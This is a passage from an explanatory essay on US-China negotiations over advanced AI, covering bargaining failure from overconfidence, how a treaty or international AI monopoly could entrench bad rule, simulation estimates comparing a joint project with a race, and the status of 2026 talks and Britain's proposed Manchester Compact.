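Two states can despise each other's values and still have a lot to bargain over, because extinction would leave both with nothing. But the bargain fails if each is too confident of winning. If both believe they have an 80% chance, each will demand at least 63% of the total, so no division can satisfy both. Officials who exaggerate their country's lead may therefore do harm even if they never start a race, because they make a fair division seem like surrender.

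It is also unclear who would enforce the division once one side had pulled ahead. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, for example if each side could prove to the other that its systems would keep to the deal. Until somebody shows that this works, the weaker side would have to trust the stronger side to keep a promise it made before it was strong enough to break it.

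### How an agreement could entrench bad rule

A treaty that ends the danger of conquest also protects the governments that sign it. If the United States and China promised never to use AI to overthrow each other's governments, the Chinese Communist Party would no longer have to fear foreign intervention, and it could use obedient AI to end the threat from its own people. An American president who wanted to stay in office could benefit from the same protection.

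An international monopoly would concentrate power even further. Rendall and colleagues list proposals to put all advanced AI research under one body, modelled on the American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Like the imaginary Strong World Government, such a body might start with excellent rules but be impossible to remove if it later went wrong. Inspection adds to the danger, because a network of chips that can block forbidden programs could be used to stop a dissident or a rival political party as well as a reckless laboratory.

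Based on the simulation's figures, a joint project with a 98% chance of survival could make the future up to 23% less valuable and still be as good as an even race. If the United States were sure to win the race, the limit would be 13%. It would therefore be worth accepting a somewhat stifling world order to avoid a dangerous race, but probably not a permanent joint dictatorship.

Negotiators could write the rules to reduce this risk. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several approvers to agree to any change in the rules on the chips, with a basic set of rules that serves as a bill of rights. But giving each approver a veto also protects bad rules from reform. Giving the agreement an end date would keep it from becoming permanent by accident, but the parties might start preparing to race as the date approached.

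### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials now discuss AI regularly, but they are not discussing a joint project. Trump and Xi's September agreement set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

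On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to the modest cooperation that Rendall and colleagues recommend, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week after Bessent spoke, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The channel also depends on each government choosing to report its own accidents, so it can't detect a government that hides them.

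Trump and Xi agreed on their joint guardrails at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November and also discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. None of this seems to support even a 12% chance of a joint project. The talks may still make one easier to negotiate later, particularly if an accident frightens both governments.

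Britain wants a wider agreement, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for people to be able to intervene in what AI systems do, for developers to report incidents, and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). None of these measures would limit how powerful AI becomes, which may make them easier for the United States and China to accept.

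Even so, Burnham has a hard job. Trump opposed global AI rules when Burnham promoted them at the United Nations in September (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026). Burnham is also putting the international agreement ahead of a British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The compact was still a proposal on 4 December. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes a very tight timetable, disagreements inside the British effort, American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from the technology companies.
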